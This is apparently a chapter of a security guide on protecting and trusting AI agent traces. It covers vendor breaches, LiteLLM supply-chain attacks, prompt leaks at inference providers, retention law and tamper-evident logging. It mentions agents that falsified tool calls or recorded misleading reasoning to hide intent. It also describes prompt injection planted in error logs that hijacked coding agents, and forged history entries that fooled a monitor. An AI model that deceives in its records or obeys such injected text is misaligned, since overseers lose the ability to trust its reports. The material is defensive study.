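Braintrust has confirmed the intrusion and said that it affected at least one customer. It has also confirmed that the account contained customers' keys (Secure Blink, 2026), but the extent of the theft is less certain. Braintrust thought the intruder had probably gained access to the keys through the account, and three more customers reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models, but the company had not found any broader exposure when it issued its statement. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that Braintrust had probably stored keys for Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Stripe and other well-known firms, but this is an outsider's inference and doesn't show that anyone took those keys.

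SecurityWeek mentions no theft of prompts or traces. This is only mildly reassuring because, in the first days of an investigation, a company usually knows more about what an intruder could reach than about what the intruder copied.

A stolen key becomes useless once its owner replaces it, which is not true of a stolen customer record. However, the vendor's customers have to replace the keys themselves, and a company that used the same key in its own products had to update those products at the same time. A company that gives the monitoring vendor a separate key can revoke it and interrupt only the evaluations. An unexplained jump in that key's use also points to where the leak happened, and a spending limit on it caps the loss.

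### Malicious releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a company reach many model providers through one gateway, which can also log requests and run guardrails. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched the machine they ran on for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

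PyPI quarantined the releases after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, the company that first reported them to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the software could also spread to clusters of other machines, and that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion, which made the warning harder to follow.

LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its software before release. The scanner needed access to the release process, so an attacker who controlled the scanner may have gained that access too.

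The risk depended largely on how people had installed LiteLLM. LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected. Its official container image was also unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components. People were at risk if they installed or upgraded the package from PyPI that day without specifying a safe version. Some of them may not have chosen LiteLLM themselves, since agent frameworks and other packages can install it automatically. LiteLLM told anyone who had run either compromised release to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

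A second attack defeated part of that protection on 21 October, when LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) reports that this version reached PyPI and the container registries, stole credentials and loaded remote-control tools. The company's private release for enterprise customers was unaffected.

Checking the signature would not have helped, because the signature was genuine. It showed that the software came from LiteLLM's release process, which the attacker had taken over. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, so attackers have one less secret to steal, but a hijacked release process might still sign malicious code. Waiting a few days before installing a new version would have avoided both attacks, but this practice also delays urgent security fixes.

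### Two flaws that exposed the gateway

Those fixes can be urgent. On 13 October the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in LiteLLM. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one of them, CVE-2026-35029, let an ordinary user change the gateway's settings while it ran, and potentially then take over the whole server, because the software did not check the user's permissions. The other, CVE-2026-59823, let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so obtain the keys to AI providers.

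Check Point says that anyone with an account on a vulnerable gateway could have taken it over. This requirement blocks outsiders who have no login, but many employees and applications may have accounts, and an attacker could use one whose password has leaked. Infosecurity Magazine reports no attacks that used either flaw.

It lists 1.83.9 as the version that fixed both flaws, while LiteLLM (2026) lists 1.83.0 as the fix for CVE-2026-35029. A company running 1.83.9 or later has both fixes, but it needs at least 1.84.0 to fix another flaw that, under three specific conditions, could give someone access to management functions without logging in.

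An intruder who can change a gateway's settings may be able to switch off its guardrails, because the settings can include which guardrails run. The intruder could also change the traffic. VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes a test of 28 paid and 400 free AI routers, services that forward requests to models. Nine of them added malicious code to the tool calls they returned, and 17 of the free ones touched AWS keys that the researchers had planted. The researchers found these routers in online shops and public communities, so the proportions are weak evidence about gateways that companies run themselves. But an intruder who controls any gateway could do the same, because no major provider gives customers a way to verify that a response arrived unchanged.

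At the support company, the harness would receive an altered email call and treat it as the model's own request. A guardrail inside the gateway wouldn't stop the call, since the intruder controls the gateway, but a recipient check in the harness would still work. A company should therefore avoid placing its only enforcement point in the component that holds its keys.

### The Dragos experiment

A prompt can also leak after it leaves the company. Aggregators such as OpenRouter accept requests for many models and pass them to inference providers, the firms that run the models on their own machines. From July to November 2026 the security company Dragos sent nearly two million test prompts to AI services to find out who read them along the way. HD Moore, its chief research officer, led the work.

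Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, including a web address and keys to an empty AWS account. These secrets worked like the planted customer records described earlier. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, explains that Moore sent each secret only once, to one provider. When somebody opened the address or tried the keys, the researchers could identify which prompt had leaked and the route it had taken. The method misses anyone who reads a prompt without using the secrets, so more prompts may have leaked than it detected.

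Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports the most serious finding, evidence of at least three break-ins at inference providers. In the largest, attackers stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers processed the keys and prompts together.

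The provider had rejected some of the stolen prompts before they reached a model. Moore concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. If he is right, deleting every prompt once the model had answered would not have prevented the theft.

Dragos also found that resellers on an inference marketplace could read and keep their customers' prompts using the marketplace's ordinary logging functions. Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and tracked which routes led to someone using the planted credentials. He concluded that certain resellers had passed logged data to the people who tried them. A security team looking for an intrusion would have found none, because the people who read the logs had permission to do so.

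Many services offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers routinely after processing them. Yet systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two thirds among requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. The setting clearly gave little protection, and Moore writes that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The higher share doesn't show that the setting attracted attention, since the marked requests may have taken different routes.

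### What the companies replied

Moore told Reuters that the laboratory was MiniMax. In The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, the company said its own security system had collected links from messages that came through other providers, stored them, and opened some to check for threats. MiniMax said it had kept no full conversations, had deleted the links and had stopped the practice. It also said it had found no evidence, in the requests it examined, that conversations had reached third parties.

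This plausibly explains much of what Dragos saw. The addresses were opened repeatedly from a connection in Singapore two to three days after the requests, as an automatic scanner might. The explanation also means that a security check stored and used parts of prompts that customers had asked the service not to keep. A private link can be as sensitive as a password if anyone who has it can open the document.

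One planted link appeared weeks later in a workplace chat and was opened there on devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Researchers also detected attempts to download private code collections named in the prompts. According to BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns*, MiniMax addressed neither finding in its statement, and nobody has established who made the download attempts or whether they succeeded.

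On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three inference providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each one provider's access point for a particular model. It found no breach of its own systems. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter will also adapt the Dragos method for continuous testing and require endpoints to pass validation before they regain the label.

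ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but OpenRouter had not identified them by 1 December. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* confirms only that all three had published disclosures. Their accounts, as ENTER.CO relays them, describe three different ways to lose data:

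- **Together AI** said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider then tested secrets found in them.
- **Phala** said that an attacker had taken over a server that processed requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November.
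- **Novita** said that a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November.

Deleting the samples promptly would have protected Together AI's customers, but it would not have stopped the attacker at Phala from reading new requests as they arrived. Novita's customers needed a way to test where their prompts went.

Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) points out that the experiment does not show that all AI providers leak. A company also cannot use it to calculate the risk of its own route, because the published results mostly count leaks without giving a rate for each provider. The company can instead plant a few secrets in its own prompts to test for leaks.

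Guardrails need the same test, because when the support company sends a suspicious run to a second model to judge, that model's provider also receives the 400 records. Using a different provider for the judge may make its errors more independent of the agent's, but it gives another company access to the data. Removing keys and identities first, as Snowflake does, reduces this exposure.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

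An investigator would like the company to record everything and keep it for years, which would also suit a thief. The simplest compromise is to delete traces sooner, but how much this helps depends on how long the intruder stays. Suppose the company records *v* runs a day and keeps each for *r* days. An intruder who copies the whole store and then reads new traces for another *s* days obtains

*v* · (*r* + *s*) runs

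If the company records 2,000 runs a day, an intruder who copies the stored records in a single night gets 360,000 runs if the company keeps them for 180 days, and 60,000 if it keeps them for 30. An intruder who stays for 120 days and copies new runs as they are recorded gets 600,000 or 300,000, so the shorter retention period only halves the loss.

If the company keeps traces for 30 days and discovers the intrusion after 120, investigators lose the first 90 days of traces, probably including the run in which the intrusion began. Such delays are realistic. The earliest provider breach that Dragos found began in mid-July, and Dragos published its results on 19 November.

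Other measures remove the most dangerous contents and keep the rest.

| Measure | What it keeps from a thief | What it costs an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redaction before export | Values that the filter recognises | Those values, unless the filter leaves a code in their place |
| References in place of content | The text, if the thief reaches only the traces | Searches across two stores, and dead references once the text is gone |
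| Separate keys | Access to other systems or other parts of the archive | Slower searches of encrypted data, and lost evidence if a key is lost |
| Short retention | Older runs | The beginning of anything discovered late |
| Storage under the customer's control | The archive, when an intruder breaks into the vendor | The vendor's help, unless the company grants access |

A company should redact a trace before it leaves the company's own systems, because the vendor may otherwise have the original in its storage or backups. The guardrail can still check the original call before the software redacts the stored copy.

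The filter can replace each sensitive value with a code instead of a blank. It computes the code from the value and a secret key, so the same email address always produces the same code. An investigator can then see that an address in a ticket matches the recipient of a later email without learning the address. The key is essential because without one, a thief could quickly compute the code of every possible ten-digit phone number and look up the matches.

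Only some of the detection methods described earlier still work on stored traces that contain codes. A rule that allows payments only to known payees still works, because it only has to compare two values. But a model that checks email drafts for other customers' details would have very little text to analyze.

Redaction also has to cover what the guardrails write. LiteLLM reported in March 2026 that its software could put working keys into traces. If a customer's custom guardrail returned the whole request as its result, LiteLLM logged that result, including the headers that contained the keys, and anyone with access to the telemetry could read them. Recording only a short list of permitted fields, such as the decision and its reason, is safer than trying to recognise and remove every secret.

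Masking code can also break the gateway. In August LiteLLM's developers began passing the software's record of failed requests through a function that masks credentials. The function copied the record in a way that roughly doubled its size with each retry. In September one customer's model provider kept failing while a supporting database was unreachable. A single process grew to 61 gigabytes, and users received thousands of errors. The fault was rare, but a company should test its masking code during failures as well as in normal operation.

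References help only if the two stores have different credentials. If one password opens both, a thief can follow the references from one store to the other. Encryption similarly protects an archive from someone who copies the disks, but not from someone who takes over a program that can decrypt them. Encrypting each month's data with its own key limits what one stolen key can open, and destroying an old key makes that month's data unreadable, even in forgotten backups.

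A company that keeps the archive under its control protects it from a break-in at the vendor. But the company must then handle updates and access rules itself, and a small team may be worse at this than a specialist vendor. In the March attack on LiteLLM, some people who had installed the software themselves had their credentials stolen, while customers of the hosted service were safe.

### Legal duties to log and to delete

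The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. These include AI that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that answers questions about parcels would normally not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the company also let it decide which customers may buy on credit.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
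| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keeping the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keeping the logs under its control, with the same six-month minimum |

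Article 12 sets the logging requirement for the system, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting it. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, follow the system's performance once it is in use, and monitor its operation. Article 12 does not generally require every prompt and answer to be recorded in full. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

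These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The GDPR applies to personal data in traces whether or not the system is high-risk. Article 5 lets a company process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Detecting and investigating misuse can be such a purpose, but the company has to justify recording each kind of data. Possible future use is a weak justification for keeping the full text of every ticket. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the traces remain personal data as long as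 the company can connect the codes to people.

The two laws conflict less than they appear to, because Articles 19 and 26 make the six-month minimum subject to other EU law, particularly data-protection law. A company can often meet both by keeping a sparse record of events for six months or longer and deleting the text earlier. It may have to keep more when the text is the only evidence of how the system reached an important decision about someone, such as refusing a loan.

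Under the GDPR, a company must normally notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning that someone has stolen personal data, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A vendor that stores traces for the company must tell it about a theft without undue delay. To identify whose data the thief took, the company needs a separate log of who has read the trace store.

Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and more general. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls on organisations to monitor how AI systems behave in production and to plan for incidents after deployment, but it does not specify which fields to log or how long to keep the logs. NIST's 2006 *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* warned that logs can capture passwords and the content of emails.

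The support company could combine these measures in a plan like the one below. The periods are examples, and the company would have to justify them for its own data.

| Record | How long to keep it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time, tool, number of records read, guardrail decision and approval | 12 months | Contains little to steal and helps with late discoveries |
| Sender and recipient, as codes | 12 months | Shows whether the same person appears in several runs |
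| Text of tickets, drafts and tool results | 30 days, in a separate store | Most useful to a thief |
| Full record of a run under investigation | Until the case closes | Deletion would destroy evidence |
| Passwords and provider keys | Never record them | An investigation needs to know which key the agent used, not its value |

Suppose a customer complains in the fourth month that a stranger knows their address. The reviewer can find a run in which an outside ticket led the agent to read 400 records and send an email, and can see that a guardrail allowed it. The recipient's code matches the code for the ticket's sender, and the company can use its secret key to check which customer account that was. The trace store no longer has the text of the email. Unless the mail server still has a copy, the company can't tell which of the 400 customers the email described and may have to warn them all.

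## Can the records themselves be trusted?

The support company investigated a complaint four months later using a record that the agent had read 400 customer records and sent an email. That record would have been useless if an attacker had planted part of it or the harness had not recorded the email. Records can fail in four ways, and a defence against one may not prevent the others.

| Failure | Example at the support company | Main defence |
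| --- | --- | --- |
| The record is false when written | The monitor lists a stranger's address as a known contact | Accept contacts only from sources that outsiders can't write to |
| The record misleads its reader | A stored ticket contains instructions, and an AI investigator follows them | Give the investigator no power to change anything |
| Someone alters the record later | An intruder changes "400 records" to "4 records" | Chain the entries together and keep the latest code elsewhere |
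| The record is missing | The agent sends an email that never appears in the trace | Compare the trace with a record that the harness doesn't write |

### False entries in the history

The payee rule described earlier flags a transfer unless the account number has already appeared in a sender or recipient field. Anyone who can plant a convincing entry in the run's history can therefore make a new recipient look familiar. To test this, Kekatos and colleagues took the successful attacks that their rules had flagged, 403 in banking and 203 in office work. They added to each run one line naming the attacker's recipient, then applied the rules again.

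When the line looked like a directory entry, the monitor accepted the recipient in 379 of the banking runs (94%) and 201 of the office runs (99%). Quoting or forwarding the line worked equally well. Mentioning the recipient in an ordinary sentence never worked, because the monitor was a program, not a language model, and read only structured fields that it recognised by their format.

An agent reads emails and files through tools, so text planted in an email or file arrives in a tool result. A rule that ignores message text and accepts only values from tool results can therefore still fail. The office rule had this restriction and failed in 99% of the runs.

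The remedy that worked accepts a value only from the answer to a lookup the agent has made. When the agent looks up an account or contact, the monitor notes the call, and it treats a recipient as known only if the recipient appears in the response to that call. Roughly, the rule is

known(*p*) ↔ ◆ (lookup(*t*) ∧ ○ result(*t*, *p*))

where *p* is the recipient, *t* identifies the lookup, the filled diamond again means "at some point up to now", and the circle means "at the next event". A planted line fails this check, however well the attacker formats it, because it doesn't answer any lookup.

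With this rule, the monitor didn't accept the planted recipient in any of the runs. The detection rates and the number of false alarms didn't change. The two versions of the rule behave differently only under attack, so a company that tests only on ordinary traces can't tell which version is safe.

Kekatos and colleagues claim protection only against the kind of planting they tested. An attacker who can forge a lookup in the trace, or take over the tool that returns the result, can still make a recipient count as known. Even a tool that nobody has taken over may return text written by a stranger. If the support company counted a search of old tickets as a lookup, any address in a ticket could become a known contact. Only searches of data that outsiders can't write, such as the staff directory, should count as lookups.

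The customer directory is a harder case because the attacker who opened an account is listed in it. The lookup rule confirms where the address came from, but the company still needs data labels to decide whether that customer may receive the records. Kekatos and colleagues also propose accepting only contacts that existed before the run began and requiring explicit confirmation of new payees. They couldn't test either idea because the recorded runs lacked the fields they needed.

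An agent can also make false statements about itself, as some of OpenAI's test agents did when they falsified tool calls. Zhang and colleagues point out that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intent. Their monitor stores its logs where agents can't read or change them, but this doesn't stop an agent from recording misleading reasoning to begin with. They also assumed that attackers couldn't falsify the source of a record, so their detection rates may not hold where attackers can.

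A harness can reduce the risk by recording each tool call and result itself, separately from the agent's account of what it did. Readers find it hard to tell the two apart. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models records of coding runs and asked them to answer questions and quote their evidence. A program then checked who had written each quoted passage. The models correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of the runs. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from anything other than the agent's own words. A model's summary of a trace may therefore be correct but still mislead readers about how well the trace supports it.

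### Logs that contain strangers' words

Even an accurate record can be dangerous for an AI model to read. A firewall may log a blocked request word for word, including any text the attacker put in it. IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes a list of similar sources, including intrusion alerts, error trackers, phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets. If a company asks an AI agent to investigate such a record, a prompt injection can reach the agent through the tool meant to reveal attacks. Judging models are also vulnerable to prompt injection.

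The security company Tenet Security showed that attackers can plant instructions for coding agents in Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites that use Sentry publish a key that lets visitors' browsers submit reports. The key gives no access to stored data, but anyone who copies it can submit a false report. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the supposed error, the agent may follow instructions in the report and run the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that the company found 2,388 exposed organisations and that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors in controlled testing.

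In August, Tenet presented similar attacks through Cloudflare, which runs firewalls for websites, and Datadog. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports a 90% success rate for the Cloudflare attack against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The agent changed settings that control where a company's web traffic and email go. The firewall had blocked all of the attacker's requests, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. But its log still passed the attacker's text to an agent that had more access than the attacker did.

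Tenet also planted a report that Sentry's own AI analyst, Seer, read and summarised. Seer repeated the planted advice as its own finding, and a coding agent then trusted the advice because it came from Seer. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness in agents that delegate work.

Tenet counts 2,388 organisations as exposed because outsiders can submit false reports to them. The attack also requires an agent that reads the reports and can run commands, so these organisations are not confirmed victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes half of Fortune 500 companies as vulnerable, which seems to reflect how many use the products (42% use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog). Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, and confirmed that six of them are Fortune 500 companies. The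 success rates come from tests by Tenet, which sells protection for agents.

Tenet reported the attacks to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. By its account, everything fixable had been fixed before the August talk, but the suppliers acknowledged that they could not close the underlying weakness at their end. Callahan writes in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. The suppliers have a point, because an error tracker must accept reports from strangers' browsers and can't recognise every sentence that a model might treat as an instruction. They could still mark which fields outsiders can write to, so that a harness can treat those fields as untrusted.

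Telling the agent to be careful is a weak defence. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the attacker's code even when they were instructed to ignore it. Limiting what an agent can do after it reads a log is more dependable. An investigator that can search traces and write a report, but can't run commands or change settings, can't act on a wrong conclusion. It should also have no internet access, since a hijacked investigator could leak the traces it reads. Tenet also recommends blocking outgoing connections by default.

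A person or a separate program can then make any change the investigator proposes. The person approving it should see the exact change and the log entries behind it, with outsiders' text clearly marked. Requiring approval only for changes would mean fewer requests and let a read-only investigator work without interruption. Tenet recommends approval for every command an agent wants to run, but the results on permission prompts suggest that people would soon stop reading the requests.

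The harness should also label log text as untrusted, even when it comes from the company's own monitoring tool, and keep the label when a model summarises the text. Seer's finding would then still have been labelled untrusted when it reached the coding agent. A strict trust rule stops many ordinary agents from finishing their work, as the FIDES tests showed, but it hinders an investigator little because an investigator doesn't need to take any consequential action.

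### How a hash chain reveals changes

An intruder in the trace store might change "400 records" to "4 records" to hide a theft. Careful readers often miss such a change. Dai and colleagues altered one item in copies of 115 records and asked three models and a group of people whether each record had been altered.

| Reader | Altered copies identified | Originals wrongly called altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
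| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

A hash, the short fingerprint of a text, is much better at detecting changes, because even a small change to the text gives a different hash. For a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A hash chain computes each new hash from the latest event and the hash before it:

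*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is event number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts. The chain begins with a fixed value *h*₀. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an early event also changes all the later hashes.

The four events of the support agent's run show how this works. Suppose each event is a single number, *h*₀ is 0, and the hash is the remainder after dividing 31*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ by 997. The second event's hash, for example, is 31 · 12 + 1 = 373.

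| Event | Number *e*ᵢ | Original hash | Hash if 400 becomes 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket 12 arrives | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent reads 1 record | 1 | 373 | 373 |
| Agent reads 400 records | 400 | 996 | 600 |
| Agent drafts 1 email | 1 | 967 | 655 |

If the intruder changes only the number of records, the stored hash is still 996 but a fresh calculation gives 600, so the check fails at the third event. But anyone can compute the hashes, so an intruder who can write to the store can replace the last two with 600 and 655. The altered chain then passes every internal check. To detect the change, the company needs a copy of the original final hash, 967, in a place the intruder can't reach.

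That copy also reveals deletions at the end. Without it, an intruder could remove the email draft and leave a valid chain of three events. (The function in the example is far too simple for real use, since reading 1,397 records would give the same hash as reading 400.)

The company must copy the latest hash often, because an intruder can still rewrite any events recorded after the last copy. With 2,000 runs a day and four events in each, the company records about 333 events an hour. An intruder could rewrite up to that many if the company copies the hash every hour, but only about six if it copies the hash every minute.

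Designers have proposed several places to keep the hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, suggests storage that prevents overwriting or a transparency log, which outsiders can check. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a timestamp from a trusted service to the sealed record of each run, a method it traces to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to prove when a document existed. The best choice depends on whom the company has to convince. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator controls an append-only log, people still have to trust the operator. Keeping the hash with another department may be enough to detect an outside intruder, but it won't reassure a customer who suspects the company itself.

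A hash chain can include a hash of the content instead of the content itself, as aiAuthZ does. The company can then delete ticket text after 30 days, as the last section suggested, add an entry recording the deletion, and still verify the chain. For short values such as phone numbers, the company should use codes computed with a secret key, as it does when it redacts traces.

### What a valid chain leaves open

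The company can use a hash chain to verify that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true or complete when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and then made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, because the harness computed the hashes from the false entries.

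*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system for tamper-evident agent logs. The system aims to detect changes to recorded events while adding less than a millisecond per event, but its goals explicitly exclude guaranteeing that every event reaches the recorder.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing or chaining can close this gap. Suppose the support company claims that a manager approved every email its agent sent outside the company. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both approved. In another, it also sent a third without approval, and the harness didn't record it. The harness's log, its signatures, its hashes and any copies kept elsewhere are the same in both histories. A check that reads only this log must give the same result in both, so it can't confirm the claim in the first history and reject it in the second.

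Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented case in which a signed log lists three emails but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness didn't record, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The gateway's records can show which of these happened only if they also include which program sent each message.

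Disproving the claim takes less evidence than confirming it, because one unapproved email is enough. But the log of approvals must be complete for the relevant period. If the company has lost an hour of that log, an email with no recorded approval may still have been approved. Zhao would then call the claim undecidable and name the missing record, which is more useful than guessing. The company can treat the lost log as a separate failure and fix it.

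### Finding missing records

The easiest way to find lost entries is to number them. If the harness numbers the events in a run and the trace store receives events 1, 2 and 4, event 3 is missing. The check in aiAuthZ separately reports gaps in the numbers, broken links between entries, and entries that don't match their hashes, so an investigator can tell a lost entry from an edited one.

Events have to be numbered where they originate. If the trace store numbers them on arrival, an event lost on the way leaves no gap. Numbering within a run also doesn't show whether the final event was lost, so each run needs a closing entry with the total number of events. The harness should number the runs as well, since a whole run could disappear. None of these measures can detect an event for which the harness never created an entry, because that event never received a number.

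Regular test events can reveal some of these faults. The company runs a known, harmless action, such as reading an invented customer's record, and checks that the expected entry arrives. If a fault loses a share *q* of entries at random, the chance that at least one of *n* test entries goes missing is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fault loses 1% of entries at random, 100 test events have about a 63% chance of revealing it, and 300 have about a 95% chance. But faults are often not random. Copilot's audit log lacked entries when users asked for a summary without a link, so a test that always asked for the link would have missed the problem however often it ran. The tests should cover each tool, each type of request and each setting that affects logging.

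An alarm that goes off when no records arrive detects a complete failure. At 2,000 runs a day, the support company averages about 1.4 runs a minute. If tickets arrived independently and at a steady rate, a ten-minute gap would have a probability of about one in a million and would justify an alarm. At night, with perhaps one ticket every ten minutes, a gap of that length would be normal. Sending a test event every minute solves this, because the alarm then doesn't depend on customers. The program that raises the alarm must run outside the monitoring system, or the same failure could stop both.

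### A second record outside the harness

If the harness never recorded an event, the omission can be found only by comparing its record with another one. Dai and colleagues looked for such a record in the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept one that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Three kept an append-only log written by that same software, and the other 13 kept nothing similar. A language model made these judgments, and a second model from another company also found no framework that met the standard.

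The researchers then built a second record, called a ledger. A separate process logs every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness starts and every file that changes. It chains the entries and gets outside timestamps for them. Kernel-level monitoring could supply the program and file data. In the most strictly controlled runs, the harness could reach the outside world only through the logging process and had no permission to write to the ledger.

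A program compares the ledger with the harness's record. If an entry appears only in the ledger, the harness left it out, and if it appears only in the harness's record, the harness invented or changed it. Each record format needs its own short set of rules for splitting the record into entries, and exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

| Test | False or altered records reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
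| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness that wrote false records | 28 of 28 | Not reported |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs with two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last two tests are the most informative because the researchers fixed the rules before the runs. In the DeepSeek test, they added some exemptions after seeing the records, so the count of one false alarm there is too favourable.

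The comparison also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness refused the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 GPT-5.5 runs. The refused calls never ran, so they did no damage, but an investigator trying to learn what the model had attempted would have had an incomplete record that looked orderly. The researchers found that 33 of the 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

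Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. Newly written text never passed, but all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same record did, because the rules checked only whether the sentence had occurred at all. The researchers then changed the rules so that each ledger entry could account for only one entry in the record. After a small repair, this stricter version caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

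A harness can give the model and the ledger the same false information. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before the model saw the result, so the logged messages and the record contained the same false result. The ledger also held the exit code, a number that a program returns to report success or failure. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. But an exit code contains very little information. It would be the same if a harness changed the list of customers that a successful search had returned.

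The five harnesses all worked on coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so these results may not carry over to agents that work for hours. The researchers stored the ledger in a form that took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough. The ledger also duplicates all the sensitive information in the messages. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to decide a particular claim.

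The support company could start with email, where a mistake does the most harm. Its mail server could record the time, recipient, sending program and a hash of each message, and a nightly job could compare this list with the emails in the traces. An email missing from the traces may have bypassed the harness, while one missing from the server's list may have failed to send, or the trace may be false. The two records need separate passwords and administrators. If the company used its model gateway to write the second record, someone who took over the gateway could falsify that record too.

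The company controls both records, so it could still falsify them. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls and found that every one matched the ledger exactly. A customer in a dispute could ask for the same comparison, but only if the provider had kept its copies. A company that chose zero data retention would have asked the provider not to keep them.
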